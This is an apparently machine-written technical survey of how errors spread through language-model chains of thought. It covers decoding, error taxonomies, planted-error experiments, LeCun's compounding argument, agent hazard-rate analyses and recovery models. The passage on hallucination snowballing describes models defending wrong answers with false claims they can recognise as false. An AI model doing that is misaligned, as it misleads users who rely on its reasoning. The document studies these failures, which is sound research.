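# Error propagation in chain-of-thought reasoning, and whether self-consistency or verification prompts reduce it

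## How a chain of thought is written and how mistakes enter it

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it gives an answer. It is made up of steps, such as a calculation, a stated fact or an inference. The model produces each step from the question and the earlier steps, so a mistake near the start can affect everything after it. Error propagation is the spread of a mistake's effects through later steps to the final answer. It matters most when people give a model a long task and nobody reads the steps as the model writes them.

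Two remedies require no retraining. Self-consistency samples several chains for one question and returns the most common final answer. A verification prompt tells a model to check an answer or step it has already produced. How well either works depends on how errors enter a chain and what happens to them afterward.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the process with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, with 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and less for each of the others. A procedure called the decoder picks one, say "all", and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is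 complete.

Each token the model writes depends on the question and on everything it has written so far. Plain decoding only appends tokens and cannot delete them. The model can write that its second line was wrong, but that line stays in the text, and later tokens still depend on it.

Decoders differ in how they pick. The model's raw output is a score z for each token, and the decoder turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out along with its one adjustable number, the temperature T:

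p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here v is the token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart that lands somewhere on a line divided into one piece per token, each as long as the token's probability. A low temperature lengthens the long pieces and shortens the short ones before the throw, while a high temperature makes their lengths more equal. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the longest piece.

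Suppose a model has just written "72 − 8 =" and gives the token 64 a probability of 0.9 and the token 68 a probability of 0.1. Greedy decoding always writes 64. Sampling writes 68 one time in ten at temperature 1, about one time in eighty at temperature 0.5, and one time in four at temperature 2.

Greedy decoding removes only the errors that come from random sampling. If the model had given 68 the higher probability, greedy decoding would have written 68 on every run. It also isn't guaranteed to find the most probable chain as a whole, because the best choice at each position need not produce the best sequence, as Wang, Che and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*. Comparing all the sequences is infeasible. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations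 only 20 tokens long.

### Getting a model to write out its steps

Chain-of-thought prompting originally relied on worked examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight word problems with worked solutions before the question. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote out its own working in the same format. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM answered 17.9% correctly without the working and 56.9% with it. (Those scores are now dated, since Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured 86.5% on GSM8K for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model about a sixtieth of PaLM's size.) Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so unlucky sampling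 did not cause PaLM's errors on the remaining 43% of problems.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it answered immediately and 14.3% when it wrote a chain of thought first. In control experiments, it solved 6.1% when the chain came after the answer and 6.4% when it wrote dots instead of reasoning. The gain therefore seems to depend on having the worked steps in the context when the model writes its answer, which means a wrong step can also lead to a wrong answer.

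The instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to start a chain without worked examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Later, developers began training reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended) describes an early case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate. Simple rules rewarded it for a correct final result and the right format. The chains it learned to write were hard to read and mixed languages. For the full model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers therefore first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and only then applied reinforcement learning.

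When the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, a chain that makes a mistake at step 2 and corrects it at step 6 earns as much of that reward as one with no mistakes. This may be part of the reason reasoning models backtrack as often as they do.

### Four kinds of mistake

A baker fills 6 trays with a dozen rolls each, and 8 of the rolls burn. She packs the rest into bags of 4 and sells them all for £3 each. The ingredients cost her £20. A correct chain of thought for calculating her profit has five steps: 6 × 12 = 72 rolls, 72 − 8 = 64 good rolls, 64 ÷ 4 = 16 bags, 16 × £3 = £48 in takings, and £48 − £20 = £28 profit.

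A model could start from a wrong fact here, for instance that a dozen is 10, and count 60 rolls on the trays. It could also make a wrong inference from true facts, such as concluding that because 8 rolls burned, there are 72 + 8 = 80 to sell. If it misreads the question, it might calculate the takings correctly and answer £48, although the question asked for profit. It could also make an arithmetic slip, correctly setting up 72 − 8 but writing 68.

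Wei and colleagues reproduce errors from LaMDA's output. The model got a fact wrong when it gave "m" as the last letter of "Friedman". It multiplied 3 × 25 × 8 and got 300 instead of 600. It wrote that a character flipped a coin when the question stated that this character did not. Other errors are harder to classify. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver, and LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 and reported 80 silver coins. Wei and colleagues class this as a failure to understand the question, though it could also be called a wrong inference. Published schemes also differ in how they classify misread questions. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives them their own category (its example is a model that computes an area when asked for a perimeter), while *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) groups them with false assumptions under "false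 premise".

Different mistakes need different fixes. Of 50 wrong LaMDA chains that Wei and colleagues sorted by hand, 8% needed only a calculator. Another 16% had one wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, and 22% lacked a single step. The remaining 54% needed heavy rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the problem. Running the model's equations through a real calculator raised its score on the benchmark by only about three points, since this corrects arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of the problem.

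### One wrong number, three continuations

Jia and Mu devised an experiment that shows what a model does after a mistake. They take a chain that led to a correct answer, alter one step, cut off everything after it, and make the model continue from there. The altered step is a planted error, a wrong step that experimenters insert to see what happens next. Planting 68 in place of 64 in the baker's second step could lead to any of three continuations:

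| Step | Correct chain | Error carried to the answer | Silent bypass | Noticed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| 2 | 72 − 8 = 64 | 72 − 8 = 68 | 72 − 8 = 68 | 72 − 8 = 68 |
| 3 | 64 ÷ 4 = 16 | 68 ÷ 4 = 17 | 64 ÷ 4 = 16 | Wait, 72 − 8 is 64. 64 ÷ 4 = 16 |
| 4 | 16 × £3 = £48 | 17 × £3 = £51 | 16 × £3 = £48 | 16 × £3 = £48 |
| 5 | £48 − £20 = £28 | £51 − £20 = £31 | £48 − £20 = £28 | £48 − £20 = £28 |

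The first continuation is error propagation. The other two are recoveries, meaning returns to a correct result after an error, and they differ in whether the model mentions the mistake. In silent bypass, the 64 in step 3 seems to come from nowhere, but the model can redo the subtraction without writing it down. The 72 and the 8 are still in the context, from the question and step 1, and nothing in the decoding forces step 3 to use the number from step 2.

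All three occur in practice. In Jia and Mu's main experiment, on Gemma, a little over a quarter of the continuations carried the planted error to a wrong answer. The split between the two kinds of recovery is much less certain. Jia and Mu used a second language model to sort the continuations, and the share of recoveries it classed as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. That wording does not affect whether the final answer is wrong, so the count of propagated errors is more reliable.

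Models also carry forward errors they make themselves. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Reasoning via Inferring with Planning*, asked the model PaLM2 to put three sentences in order. In sentence A a man decides to walk in the park, in B he is sitting on the couch absorbed in a television show, and in C he meets an old friend in the park. The right order is B, A, C. The model put A first on the grounds that it introduces the background information, then chose C because it also takes place in the park. This left only B for the third step.

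### Which of the later steps are wrong

In the column where the baker's error reaches the answer, step 2 is the first error, meaning the earliest wrong step in the chain. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are inherited errors, which are wrong because they rely on step 2. Dividing by 4 was still the right thing to do, and 68 ÷ 4 is 17. That step is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its inputs, but it is false because the baker does not have 17 bags.

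Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) make this distinction precise in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A step with a fault of its own is a "native error". A step that is sound in itself but has a false premise is an "accumulation error". Under this definition, a step that comes after a mistake can still be correct if it doesn't depend on that mistake. For example, if the model also needed to work out the £20, say from 5 sacks of flour at £4 each, that calculation could come after step 2 and still be correct.

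Two recent datasets of labelled steps handle inherited errors differently. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, keep each chain up to and including its first error and discard the rest, because people disagree about how to label the rest. When members of the team labelled about 700 steps by hand, they agreed on 87% of them, and the great majority of the disagreements were about steps that followed an initial error. In one example, a model dropped a pair of brackets while simplifying a logical expression. Its later steps, such as "not False = True", were logically correct but applied to the wrong expression.

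The other dataset keeps the whole chain. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collects chains in which models reason about sound recordings. It marks a later step as wrong if that step uses an earlier error as a premise, and gives it the same error type as the original. If a model reports a dog's bark that is not in the recording and later picks an answer because of the bark, both steps count as errors about whether a sound exists. A later step that only restates where the reasoning stands, without building on the error, counts as correct.

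The two rules label the same chain very differently. In the column where the error reaches the answer, the first rule leaves two steps in the dataset, one of them wrong, while the second leaves five, four of them wrong. For silent bypass, the first rule records the error but omits the recovery. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* instructs annotators to ignore a false claim if no later step relies on it and it does not appear in the final answer, so 72 − 8 = 68 would pass as correct. These differences make published rates of wrong steps hard to compare. The truncated dataset reports 6.6% wrong steps on GSM8K, and the audio benchmark reports 41%. Much of that gap must come from the different tasks and models, but the labelling rules widen it, since truncation allows at most one wrong step per chain.

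### Training on correct text, running on its own

Exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used, is another reason to expect trouble after a first error. In ordinary training, a model predicts each next token of an existing text, and it gets the true preceding tokens as context even if it predicted them wrongly. In use, it continues from whatever it has written. Wang and colleagues explain that this mismatch could amplify an error because, after one wrong token, the model faces an input unlike those in its training set, which makes its next prediction less reliable. Textbook solutions rarely contain a mistake like 72 − 8 = 68 in their second line, so training on them gives little guidance on how to continue after one.

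Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that it makes errors accumulate and lowers the quality of generated text. They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this accumulation. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports contrary evidence. The researchers gave a model trained on Wikipedia text several kinds of long openings, including genuine passages with the words shuffled. The model wrote fairly good prose even after the shuffled openings, which should have led to badly distorted text if errors always accumulated.

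That result applies only partly to chains of thought, because many different sentences would bring a garbled paragraph back to good English, while the baker's chain has to get back to one particular number. Reasoning models are a further complication. Reinforcement learning trains them on chains they generated themselves, including the wrong steps, which narrows the gap between the text they learn from and the text they later have to continue.

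## Two views on whether errors must compound

Exposure bias is a reason to expect a model to do worse after its first error. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger argument in 2023 that any system that writes one token at a time must fail on long outputs, however small its error rate. Other researchers think this misdescribes what models do, because most tokens carry little risk and a chain can recover from a mistake.

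### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if none of its tokens leaves, so

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training can reduce e, but as long as e is above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. On his slide, LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

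The algebra is sound, but the three assumptions behind it are in dispute. Miranda (2026) lists them in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and a chain never recovers from an error.

LeCun has defended the claim that models make errors more than the claim that their error rate, e, is constant. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman asked whether the truth might exert a "gravitational pull" on a model, since the training data presumably contain a lot of it. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that those are a tiny subset of the possible prompts. Outside that subset the model can produce nonsense, and adding a random string of characters to the prompt is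 sometimes enough to cause this. This is a good reason to think that e will never reach zero for all prompts, but it doesn't show that e stays the same throughout an answer.

In the same interview, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption." PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his slides for a September 2025 seminar put "assuming independence of errors" next to the formula.

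The assumption of no recovery comes from the picture of the tree, where a branch that leaves the correct part never rejoins it. Whether the assumption holds depends on what counts as a correct answer. The baker's chain, for example, contains the false line 72 − 8 = 68, which the model cannot delete. If a correct answer must contain no false statements, this chain has permanently left the correct part of the tree. But if a correct answer only has to end in £28, a chain that writes 68 and then repairs the error never left it. Under this second definition, hardly any single token rules out a correct answer, since the model could always go on to write that it had made a mistake. LeCun's e would then have to be the probability of making a mistake and never repairing it, which is probably much smaller than the rate of wrong tokens.

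In April 2026, LeCun still said that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### From an error rate to a horizon

The same reasoning works with steps in place of tokens. Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability of doing a step correctly. If p is constant, steps are independent and nothing repairs an error, the chance of an error-free run of n steps is p^n. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which that chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

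H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% per-step accuracy and even odds, this is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9% it is about 693.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | Steps at a 90% chance | Steps at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Chains must be much shorter when users need reliable results. A model that gets 99% of its steps right can take 69 steps for a 50% chance of making no errors, but only 10 for a 90% chance.

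The columns are much more encouraging, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) base an optimistic argument on them in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, which looks like almost no progress, but its horizon becomes ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues also calculate that, for a 50% chance of finishing, horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps require per-step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling needs a smaller improvement than the one before. Since employers often pay people for their time, Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of task a model can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions.

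Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifying assumptions resemble LeCun's, but they hold a different quantity fixed. LeCun fixes the error rate and makes the answer longer, whereas they fix the odds of success and improve the model. Both choices are legitimate, so the formula alone can't settle whether long chains can work.

### Mistakes that bring on more mistakes

The formula does not cover what a model does after its first error. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in an early experiment, reported in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the usual explanation is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some hallucinations occur instead because the model has already committed to a wrong answer and goes on to justify it.

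Suppose someone asks a model whether 97 is prime, and it starts its answer with "No". To justify that answer, it then has to give factors that don't exist. Zhang and colleagues built three sets of 500 questions whose answers need similar support. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation with at least one false claim. When the researchers showed each model its own false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The 2024 conference version adds a figure of 94% for LLaMA2-70B-chat.

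So the models mostly had the knowledge to avoid the second mistake, but made it anyway. Zhang and colleagues named this snowballing. In the slides for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, they report that it persisted when they raised the sampling temperature, used beam search (which keeps several candidate continuations going at once), or told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4 took back its wrong answer in only a very small number of cases.

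These are old models now, and the questions brought out a particular weakness, a model that answers first and explains afterward. A chain of thought puts the reasoning first. Still, the experiment bears on LeCun's assumptions in a way that is easy to get wrong. Snowballing is evidence against independence, since one error made another more likely. It doesn't make LeCun's formula any more pessimistic, though, because the formula has already counted the chain as lost by then. What it does support is the assumption of no recovery. A model that spends its next sentences defending a mistake is not on its way to correcting it. (*The Hallucination Snowball* carries the idea over to pipelines of several models: *The Hallucination Snowball* reports that 23.7% of the errors planted at the first of four stages survived undetected in the final output.)

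### A half-life for AI agents

If errors compound at a steady rate, the effect should show up in agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many actions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and recorded how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that success fell with task length roughly as a constant hazard rate would predict. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment if nothing has failed yet. When it is constant, an agent has a half-life, so one with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

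If the idea is right, the task length for 80% success should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the length for 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human 59 minutes, so it should have had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

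People succeeded at long tasks more often than they would have if their hazard rate were constant. Their success rate was 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. People may repair their errors more often than models do. Ord also raised the possibility that the human data mix strong and weak performers.

Ord gave up the constant hazard within a year. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

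S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of succeeding at a task of length t, λ sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's half-life. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for humans. Taken literally, this means an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, the opposite of compounding. Ord withdrew the earlier hypothesis because of this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

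The data don't clearly favor one curve. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted better for seven models, and METR's own S-shaped curve fitted better for another seven. Ord points out that the two differ greatly at high success rates, with the task length for 99% success one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an account without accumulating risk that explains the success rates about as well. It treats a task's duration as a difficulty rating, much like a chess player's rating, so an agent facing a long task is like a player facing a stronger opponent.

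Ord had raised a deeper problem with the falling hazard in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks are so easy that an agent never fails at them, and that in the other half it has a 2% chance of failing at each step. The average hazard at the first step is 1%. After 100 steps, 57% of the runs are still going, against 37% if every task had a hazard of 1%. Most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so their average hazard has dropped to about 0.2%. The hazard within each task is constant, but the falling average makes it look as though agents get safer as they go along.

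In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success curves like Hamilton's can't distinguish this sort of mixture from a real decline. A fitted κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks of the same kind. But if the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and the success rate of single runs falls to that level before the task length has doubled.

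For the median frontier model, the two rates matched at about 1.3 times the length in the first of METR's two data releases and 1.4 times in the second. That points to a rising hazard, which compounding errors would produce, but the result is not secure. In the first release, all five frontier models showed the effect clearly when Zhao compared runs from separate batches. In the second, three of five did, and none of ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, which the data can't confirm. And a rising hazard might only mean that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Separating these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths.

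So the half-life remains a useful rule of thumb for agents, though nobody has established in which direction it is wrong. Hamilton's conclusion that models "don't accumulate errors and get worse" goes well beyond what the curves can support.

### Fewer places to go wrong

One objection to LeCun is that PaLM solved more than three times as many GSM8K problems when it wrote out its working first. If every extra token only added risk, the longer answers should have been worse. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum debate, argues on these grounds that error does not simply rise with length. That seems right for short chains, but a more modest version of LeCun's claim could still hold. Another commenter in the debate defends one, arguing that exposure bias gets a little worse with every token a model samples, so it eventually causes problems, even if not in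 the first hundred tokens.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, think the flaw lies in using a single error rate. In the baker's chain, a great deal depends on the token that follows "72 − 8 =". Once the model has written 64 there, it can hardly go wrong in writing "good rolls" after it, because grammar and the earlier text leave little choice. Arbuzov and colleagues call the risky tokens key tokens. These are the ones that depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, such as factual claims and logical connectives. Key tokens get an error rate of their own:

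P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

k is the number of key tokens among the n tokens of the answer, and e_non is the error rate for the rest, which should approach zero as the context builds up. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate k from other researchers' measurements. In one study, about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. In other work, changing a well-chosen 5% to 10% of the tokens was enough to flip a model's decision.

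How the chance of success falls with length depends on how k grows. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of n, far more slowly than LeCun's exponential. If k levels off, so does the chance of success. If k grows with the square root of n, the chance of success falls faster than in either of those cases, but still more slowly than LeCun's exponential. For example, if k equals the square root of n, with a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others, the chance of success is 73% at 1,000 tokens and 37% at 10,000. LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% error rate to every token, gives 0.004% at 1,000.

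The evidence is about the size of k, but the conclusion depends on how k grows with n. If k is 9% of n at every length, it grows in proportion to n and the chance of success still decays exponentially. It would fall from 40% at 1,000 tokens to about 0.01% at 10,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* is inconsistent on this point. It predicts in one place that k/n is "small and stable" and assumes in another that k grows more slowly than n.

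Concentrating the same number of errors on key tokens does not improve reliability either. If a model gets 1% of all its tokens wrong and all the errors fall on the 9% that are key, it gets 11% of its key tokens wrong, and its chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error is slightly lower than LeCun's formula gives. The two-rate formula predicts better reliability only if the expected number of errors is smaller or grows more slowly with length. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that the gentler curves therefore rest on argument rather than on fits to data.

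The part of the argument that holds up is that chances for error are better counted by decision than by token. The baker's problem takes five steps whether the model uses 50 tokens or 500, and the longer version doesn't contain ten times as many chances to subtract wrongly. Counting tokens therefore exaggerates the risk of error in long answers. The view that errors compound still applies to tasks that require more decisions.

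Accumulated error may also depend on the kind of output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives limits on this error from how strongly the tokens of an output depend on one another. The error stays below a ceiling when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, which Majumdar takes to be typical of code, but it cannot fall below a certain floor when distant parts of the text all depend on each other, as in free-form writing. A given chain can still go wrong when dependence is local. Each step of the baker's chain can depend on little more than the step before it, and this is enough to carry a 68 through to a profit of £31.

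### Getting back to the right number

A chain of thought can also recover from an error. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. Earlier theoretical work had treated a chain of thought as a series of separate problems that the model solves in isolation. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, makes more accurate predictions and becomes better at correcting errors when it can also use the reasoning from earlier steps. They call this coherent chain of thought.

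The baker's chain shows why this is plausible. A model that sees only "68 good rolls, bags of 4" can only answer 17, whereas one that sees the whole chain can redo the subtraction. LeCun's critics and supporters agree that a model conditions each step on everything before it. Supporters stress that this exposes later steps to the mistake, but it also exposes them to the correct material before it, as Cui and colleagues' result illustrates.

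However, Cui and colleagues' theorem establishes only that a model corrects errors better with the earlier steps than without them, not how often it corrects them. The theorem also applies only to prompts that contain worked examples. In that setting, they found that mistakes in the middle of an example do more damage than a mistake in its final answer. They also report that including wrong solutions alongside right ones in the examples improved the model's reasoning.

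To see how much recovery could matter, it helps to put numbers on it. Miranda suggests testing LeCun's formula against a model with two states, in which a chain is either on track or off it and has some chance of returning at every step. The figures that follow are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Say that a chain in a correct state has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a chain in a wrong state has a 10% chance of recovering. If c is the share of chains in a correct state now, the share after the next step is

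c′ = 0.99c + 0.10(1 − c)

All the chains start correct. After one step 99% are still correct, and after two steps 98.1% are. The decline slows as the number of wrong chains that might recover grows. It stops when as many chains recover at each step as go wrong. If c is the fraction of chains that are correct, this happens when 0.01c = 0.10(1 − c), which gives c = 10/11, or about 91%.

| Steps | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per step | 10% chance of recovery per step |
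|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

A correct chain is equally likely to go wrong in all three columns, but in the last one an error lasts only ten steps on average. After 100 steps, 91% of the chains in that column are in a correct state: 37% of all chains never went wrong, and another 54% went wrong at least once but recovered. Even a 1% chance of recovery keeps the share of correct chains from falling to zero, although a model that is right half the time may not be much use.

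The illustration favors the recovery view in some ways. It assumes a chain is equally likely to recover however long it has been wrong, whereas a model whose errors snowball may become less likely to recover with every sentence it adds. It also counts only whether the chain is currently correct. That is enough for calculating the baker's profit, where only the final answer matters, but not for a mathematical proof, where an uncorrected false line in the middle invalidates the whole even if the last line is true. Miranda is hopeful mainly about systems with an outside checker, such as the proof checker Lean, which can reject a bad step and let the model try again.

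### Constant, independent, unrecoverable

LeCun's argument largely does not need independence, the assumption he singles out as strong. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that every step is right is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use this rule to analyse systems that check each step and retry the ones that fail, and get a product of the same form as LeCun's without assuming that the steps are independent. Even if errors depend on each other, the chance of an error-free chain shrinks exponentially with its length as long as the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, never drops below some fixed level above zero.

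The constant error rate is therefore the more important assumption. If the rate falls quickly enough along the chain, the product barely shrinks. A model with a 1% chance of error at the first step, 0.5% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on would complete 1,000 steps without an error 93% of the time. The key-token account requires a similar decline. Sinha and colleagues measured the reverse in models that answered without reasoning first. The models' accuracy fell over a long run, partly because of self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely.

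The two views differ most on recovery. The assumption that chains never recover is false as a general rule. In Jia and Mu's planted-error experiment, Gemma still reached the right answer in nearly three quarters of its continuations. Liu and colleagues likewise describe their own reliability requirement as a worst case, which a system able to repair its errors need not meet. But a model's chance of recovery depends on the task, and in particular on whether what it needs to repair the error is still available. A model can go back to 72 − 8 because both numbers are still in its context. If an agent has already emailed the baker's customers the wrong bill, it can't undo that by working out the right total afterward.

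## How often a wrong step reaches the final answer

Researchers have measured recovery either by planting an error in a chain or by looking for mistakes that models made on their own. The results seem to conflict. Most errors planted in a single step never reach the answer, but most chains in which researchers have found a natural mistake end in a wrong answer. Much of the difference probably comes from which questions each method uses.

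### One altered step

Jia and Mu's experiment follows one in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and added mistakes to them to test whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer. Jia and Mu ask the related question of how much a wrong step constrains what the model writes next.

They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT 11,390 questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and kept the 7,691 it answered correctly in three or more steps. They planted one error at a time, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain. They made the model continue from there in the same text, because a new turn asking for the answer would have let it solve the question from scratch.

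In the GSM8K chains, Jia and Mu changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. In the other chains, they inserted a false statement that called a wrong option clearly right, ruled out the correct option, reversed a conclusion, drew a misleading analogy or denied a fact. They collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma and ran smaller versions of the experiment on two other models. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that reached the final answer, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets.

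| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

If the baker's problem were like an average GSM8K question, planting 68 in Gemma's chain would make it get the £28 profit wrong about one time in 25. On BIG-Bench Hard, planted errors reached the final answer ten times as often. On all three benchmarks, Llama was less accurate than Gemma, and more of its planted errors reached the answer. This suggests that how often an error reaches the answer depends on how hard the task is for the particular model.

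Within MMLU, planted errors also reached the answer more often in subjects where Gemma was less accurate. Gemma answered 93% of the high-school psychology questions correctly, and 7.5% of the errors planted there reached the answer. It answered 36% of the college mathematics questions correctly, and 52.2% of the errors planted there reached the answer. Jia and Mu consider this their cleanest evidence. Every MMLU question has four options, and they used the same five kinds of false statement throughout.

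### Difficulty or type of error

GSM8K was both the easiest benchmark for Gemma and the only one with altered numbers and operators, so the comparison between benchmarks doesn't separate task difficulty from error type. Altered numbers and operators may be easier for models to recover from than false statements. To test the two explanations, Jia and Mu planted false statements in GSM8K chains and altered numbers in harder tasks, including multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard.

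| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error reached the answer more often on the harder task. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

That overstates the case, because the type of error can matter a great deal. On multistep arithmetic, an altered number reached the final answer more than three times as often as a false statement. The regression could not measure this difference properly because it treated multistep arithmetic as its own difficulty level and included only altered numbers at that level. Difficulty still accounted for 97.1% when Jia and Mu merged that level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, so it is probably the larger influence overall.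 But a planted error also has to affect something the model will use. On two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, altered numbers did slightly less damage than false statements. Jia and Mu attribute this to the altered numbers being mostly irrelevant to those tasks.

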